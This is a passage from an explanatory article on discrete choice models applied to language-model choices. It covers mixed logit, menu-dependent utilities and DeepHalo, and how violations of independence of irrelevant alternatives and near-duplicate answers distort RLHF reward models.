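*Mixed logit* doesn't need nests because it lets the coefficients vary. Suppose something in the model's reasoning makes it strongly favor A half the time, with log-odds of 5 for A over both B and its copy, and strongly favor B's design the other half, with log-odds of −5. It then picks A 50% of the time from the pair and 49.5% of the time from the menu of three. Letting the coefficients vary also makes the effect of removing Lalime's more sensible, since people who like one expensive restaurant tend to like another.

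Options can be close substitutes in this model only if they share features the researcher recorded. Fitting the model also requires simulation, because the formula averages over all the tastes the chooser might have. Several choices by one person help reveal that person's tastes, but a language model may reason differently on every call, so a researcher can't assume that two calls reflect the same tastes.

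Mixed logits are very flexible, but Train's *Mixed Logit* (2012) guarantees that flexibility only for random-utility models, which exclude choosers whose utilities change with the menu. *Multinomial probit*, which uses normally distributed noise and can give every pair of options its own correlation, has the same limit. With eight products, its noise alone has 27 parameters, and Imbens and Wooldridge warn that data on first choices are rarely enough to estimate them precisely. They recommend mixed logit instead.

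### Utilities that depend on the menu

Gemini 3.5 Flash's choices among email tools show that shared noise can't always explain violations of independence. Leaving position aside, its coefficients imply that when one of three tools has a fuller description and the other two have brief ones, it picks the tool with the fuller description 94% of the time. When two tools have the fuller description, it picks the one with the brief description 76% of the time. In a random-utility model, removing an option can't make any remaining option less likely to be chosen. Removing a tool with the brief description from the first menu, or one with the fuller description from the second, leaves one of each. Gemini would then have to pick the fuller description at least 94% of the time and the brief one at least 76% of the time. These probabilities add up to more than 100%, so no nested logit, mixed logit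 or probit with fixed utilities can describe these choices.

McFadden's *universal logit*, also called the *mother logit*, keeps the logit formula but lets each option's utility depend on everything else on the menu. As *DeepHalo* explains, it can match any set of choice probabilities, because the researcher can set each utility to the logarithm of the probability observed on that menu. For the same reason, the unrestricted model makes no predictions about untested menus. It is useful for forecasting only if the researcher limits how options can affect one another.

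Models commonly allow effects only between pairs of options. In the copy example, the copy's presence lowers B's utility by ln 2, and B's presence lowers the copy's by the same amount. The exponentials for A, B and the copy are then 1, ½ and ½, which gives exactly 50%, 25% and 25%. Suppose the shop adds a second copy and A still gets half the picks. The utility of each version of B is now lowered by ln 2 twice, so its exponential is ¼, and the model predicts 57% for A. Correcting this requires another term for the joint effect of two copies. The table compares predictions from models with parameters that fit the first two menus.

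| Model | A and B | With one copy | With two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share for A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Conditional logit, fitted to equal numbers of the first two menus | 59% | 41% | 32% |
| Nested logit, *ρ* close to zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed logit, tastes of 5 and −5 | 50% | 49.5% | 49% |
| Menu-dependent utilities, pair effects only | 50% | 50% | 57% |

Nested logit does best because the researcher has specified which options are copies. The menu-dependent model is more flexible and fits the first two menus perfectly, but it predicts the third less accurately than the two simpler models do.

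*DeepHalo* is a neural network designed to control this flexibility. It uses the same function to convert each option's features into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the menu, and uses the average to adjust each option's numbers. One layer of this adjustment captures the effects of single options on one another, and each further layer allows effects that involve one more option. A researcher can therefore start with one layer and add a second only if it improves the network's predictions on menus it wasn't trained on. Because the effects depend on features, the network can also estimate how a new product would affect the others, which a model with a separate coefficient for every pair of products can't do.

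The utility model assumes that the order of the options does not matter, so reordering the menu reorders the utilities without changing their values. This assumption is false for most language models. A researcher could include each option's position among its features, which would also let the effect of position depend on the rest of the menu, but the experiment would then have to vary positions and menus separately.

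### Varying which options are present

None of these models can estimate menu effects from data in which every menu is the same. If a researcher shows only A and B, an AI model that is indifferent between them picks A half the time, and so does one that strongly prefers A in half the trials and B in the other half. Adding a copy of B to some menus distinguishes the two. From those menus, the indifferent model picks A a third of the time, while the one with strong preferences still picks it about half the time.

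The simplest design shows each pair with and without each possible third option. Eight products give 28 pairs and 56 menus of three. Each menu of three contains three pairs, so these 84 menus cover all 168 ways of adding one product to a pair. Showing every menu in every order takes 392 prompts, which is manageable for open-weight models, but closed models need many more calls.

Restricting the menus in this way also makes IIA easier to test. Under Seshadri and Ugander's square-root rule, the minimum number of choices needed to test 20 options is about 50 times smaller with all pairs and menus of three than with all possible menus. Some effects may appear only on longer menus, so a researcher who wants to describe a page of eight products should also test pages of eight with one product replaced.

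Whether an option is present has to vary independently of the order, or the false position effect returns. The added option should also appear in every position, because a third option's position affected how much it shifted Jev's odds. A control with an unrelated third option helps separate the effect of a particular product from the effect of a longer list.

Developers can instead restore independence by having the system score each option separately, though this made Jev less accurate.

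### Reward models

The same assumption affects how developers train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), human annotators see several answers to a prompt and pick the one they like best. Developers fit a *reward model*, a network that scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually fit the reward model as a conditional logit in which the score is the systematic utility.

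*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) shows how a logit model can reward the wrong answers when independence fails. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and neither group cares about differences within a kind. A menu contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its picks evenly, so the popular answers get 30% each and the unpopular one gets 40%. The logit then scores the unpopular answer higher by ln(40/30), or 0.29. With one answer of each kind on the menu, the popular one would have scored higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41.

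They prove a general condition for menus of three or more answers, assuming that annotators divide into two such groups. Training drives the language model towards the unpopular kind of answer if, on menus that contain both kinds, the popular kind's average share of the answers is larger than its share of the annotators. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer the popular kind and the original model produces it 80% of the time, it makes up 66% of the answers on mixed menus of four, so training fails. With two answers, a mixed menu is always half and half, so training succeeds. Training is therefore more likely to fail when the original model already gives most people what they want.

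The failure also affects *direct preference optimization*, a popular method that trains the language model on the picks without a separate reward model. This is because it has the same optimum as the two-step method, as Xu and colleagues prove.

The researchers tested the prediction with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, with instructions to choose an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It picked GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether the menu had two answers or four. The researchers trained a reward model on 800 menus of each type and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

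| Answers on each training menu | Share of test pairs where the reward model agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|
| One from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 | About 70% |
| One from GPT-3.5, three from GPT-4 | Below 50% |

After training on menus of four, the reward model tended to give GPT-3.5's answers the higher score, because 70% split three ways is about 23% per answer, less than the 30% for the single short one. The experiment shows that this failure can occur in a neural network of practical size. It used only one question and simulated annotators, so it doesn't show how often real training data have this problem.

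Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert each choice from a long menu into several pairs, with the chosen answer beating each of the others, but this does not help in their own example. The two popular answers each beat the unpopular one in 30% of trials, which gives them 60 wins together per 100 trials. The unpopular answer beats both popular ones in 40% of trials, which gives it 80 wins. The score difference is again ln(80/60), or 0.29 in favour of the unpopular answer. Asking annotators to compare real pairs would fix the problem, because those who prefer the popular answers would no longer have to split their picks between them.

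Some training methods fail even with real pairs. *Inclusive learning* aims for a language model that produces each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and it uses the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer as the score. If people prefer the first kind 60% of the time, training should make each answer of that kind 1.5 times as probable as each answer of the second. But with 10 answers of the first kind and 100 of the second, the first kind's total probability is 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, instead of 60%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because a long idea can be worded in more ways than a short one, but they did not test that on real language models.

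### Near-copies in pairwise data

Comparing answers in pairs protects a reward model from vote splitting, but near-copies of an answer can still distort the model's scores when annotators disagree. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if a reward model can give every answer any score, the usual fit ranks answers by their average chance of beating the other answers in the data. This average, which voting theorists call the *Borda score*, depends on which other answers are included, so adding near-copies can change the ranking.

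Suppose annotators prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 55% of the time and Y to Z 70% of the time. The table shows the average win rates before and after adding a near-copy of Z.

| Answer | Average win rate, one Z | Average win rate, Z and a copy |
|---|---|---|
| X | (60 + 55)/2 = 57.5% | (60 + 55 + 55)/3 = 56.7% |
| Y | (40 + 70)/2 = 55.0% | (40 + 70 + 70)/3 = 60.0% |

Adding the copy moves Y into first place, even though the copy provides no information about X or Y and most annotators still prefer X. This can't happen if all annotators share the same utilities and follow the logit model, because an answer with a higher utility then has a better chance of beating every opponent.

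Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-copies and propose a correction. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together, and weight it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. In the example, Z and its copy would share roughly the weight Z had alone, and X would stay in first place.

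Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit changes very little when someone adds a sufficiently close copy. The proof assumes that annotators give similar answers similar rewards, and that there are enough comparisons between every pair of answers. In practice, each answer may appear in only one comparison, so they suggest grouping similar answers first. The survey points out that the repair also depends on the measure of distance. Developers therefore have to decide what makes two answers similar, although they no longer have to find duplicates.

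In a demonstration, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art after the team added near-copies to the data. With the weighted fit, the rewards for all three topics changed little. The team designed this case to show the problem and says it is not evidence of how common near-copies are in real training data.

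Another approach doesn't use scores. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities for giving each answer, chosen so that annotators would not, on balance, prefer the answers from any other set of probabilities. In the example, X beats every other answer, so the lottery always gives X, with or without the copy of Z. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains language models towards such a lottery. According to the survey, exact copies have no effect on a maximal lottery, but near-copies can change it however close they are. For example, if someone adds a version of X that beats the original 50.1% of the time and does equally well against the rest, all the probability moves to the new version, even though what users read changes little.

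Procaccia and colleagues prove that it can be impossible to recover the average reward from pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited comparisons and only two annotators who disagree. If both annotators have log-odds of 0.41 for X over Y, X wins 60% of the time. The same is true if one has log-odds of 10 and the other −1.39, but the average is then 4.3 instead of 0.41.

Asking annotators to choose among three options can supply some of the missing information. The survey cites work by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues in which asking for the best of three answers identified the population's preferences almost completely, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured. Such choices bias a reward model's estimates if it assumes IIA, but they can improve the estimates of a model that allows for disagreement.
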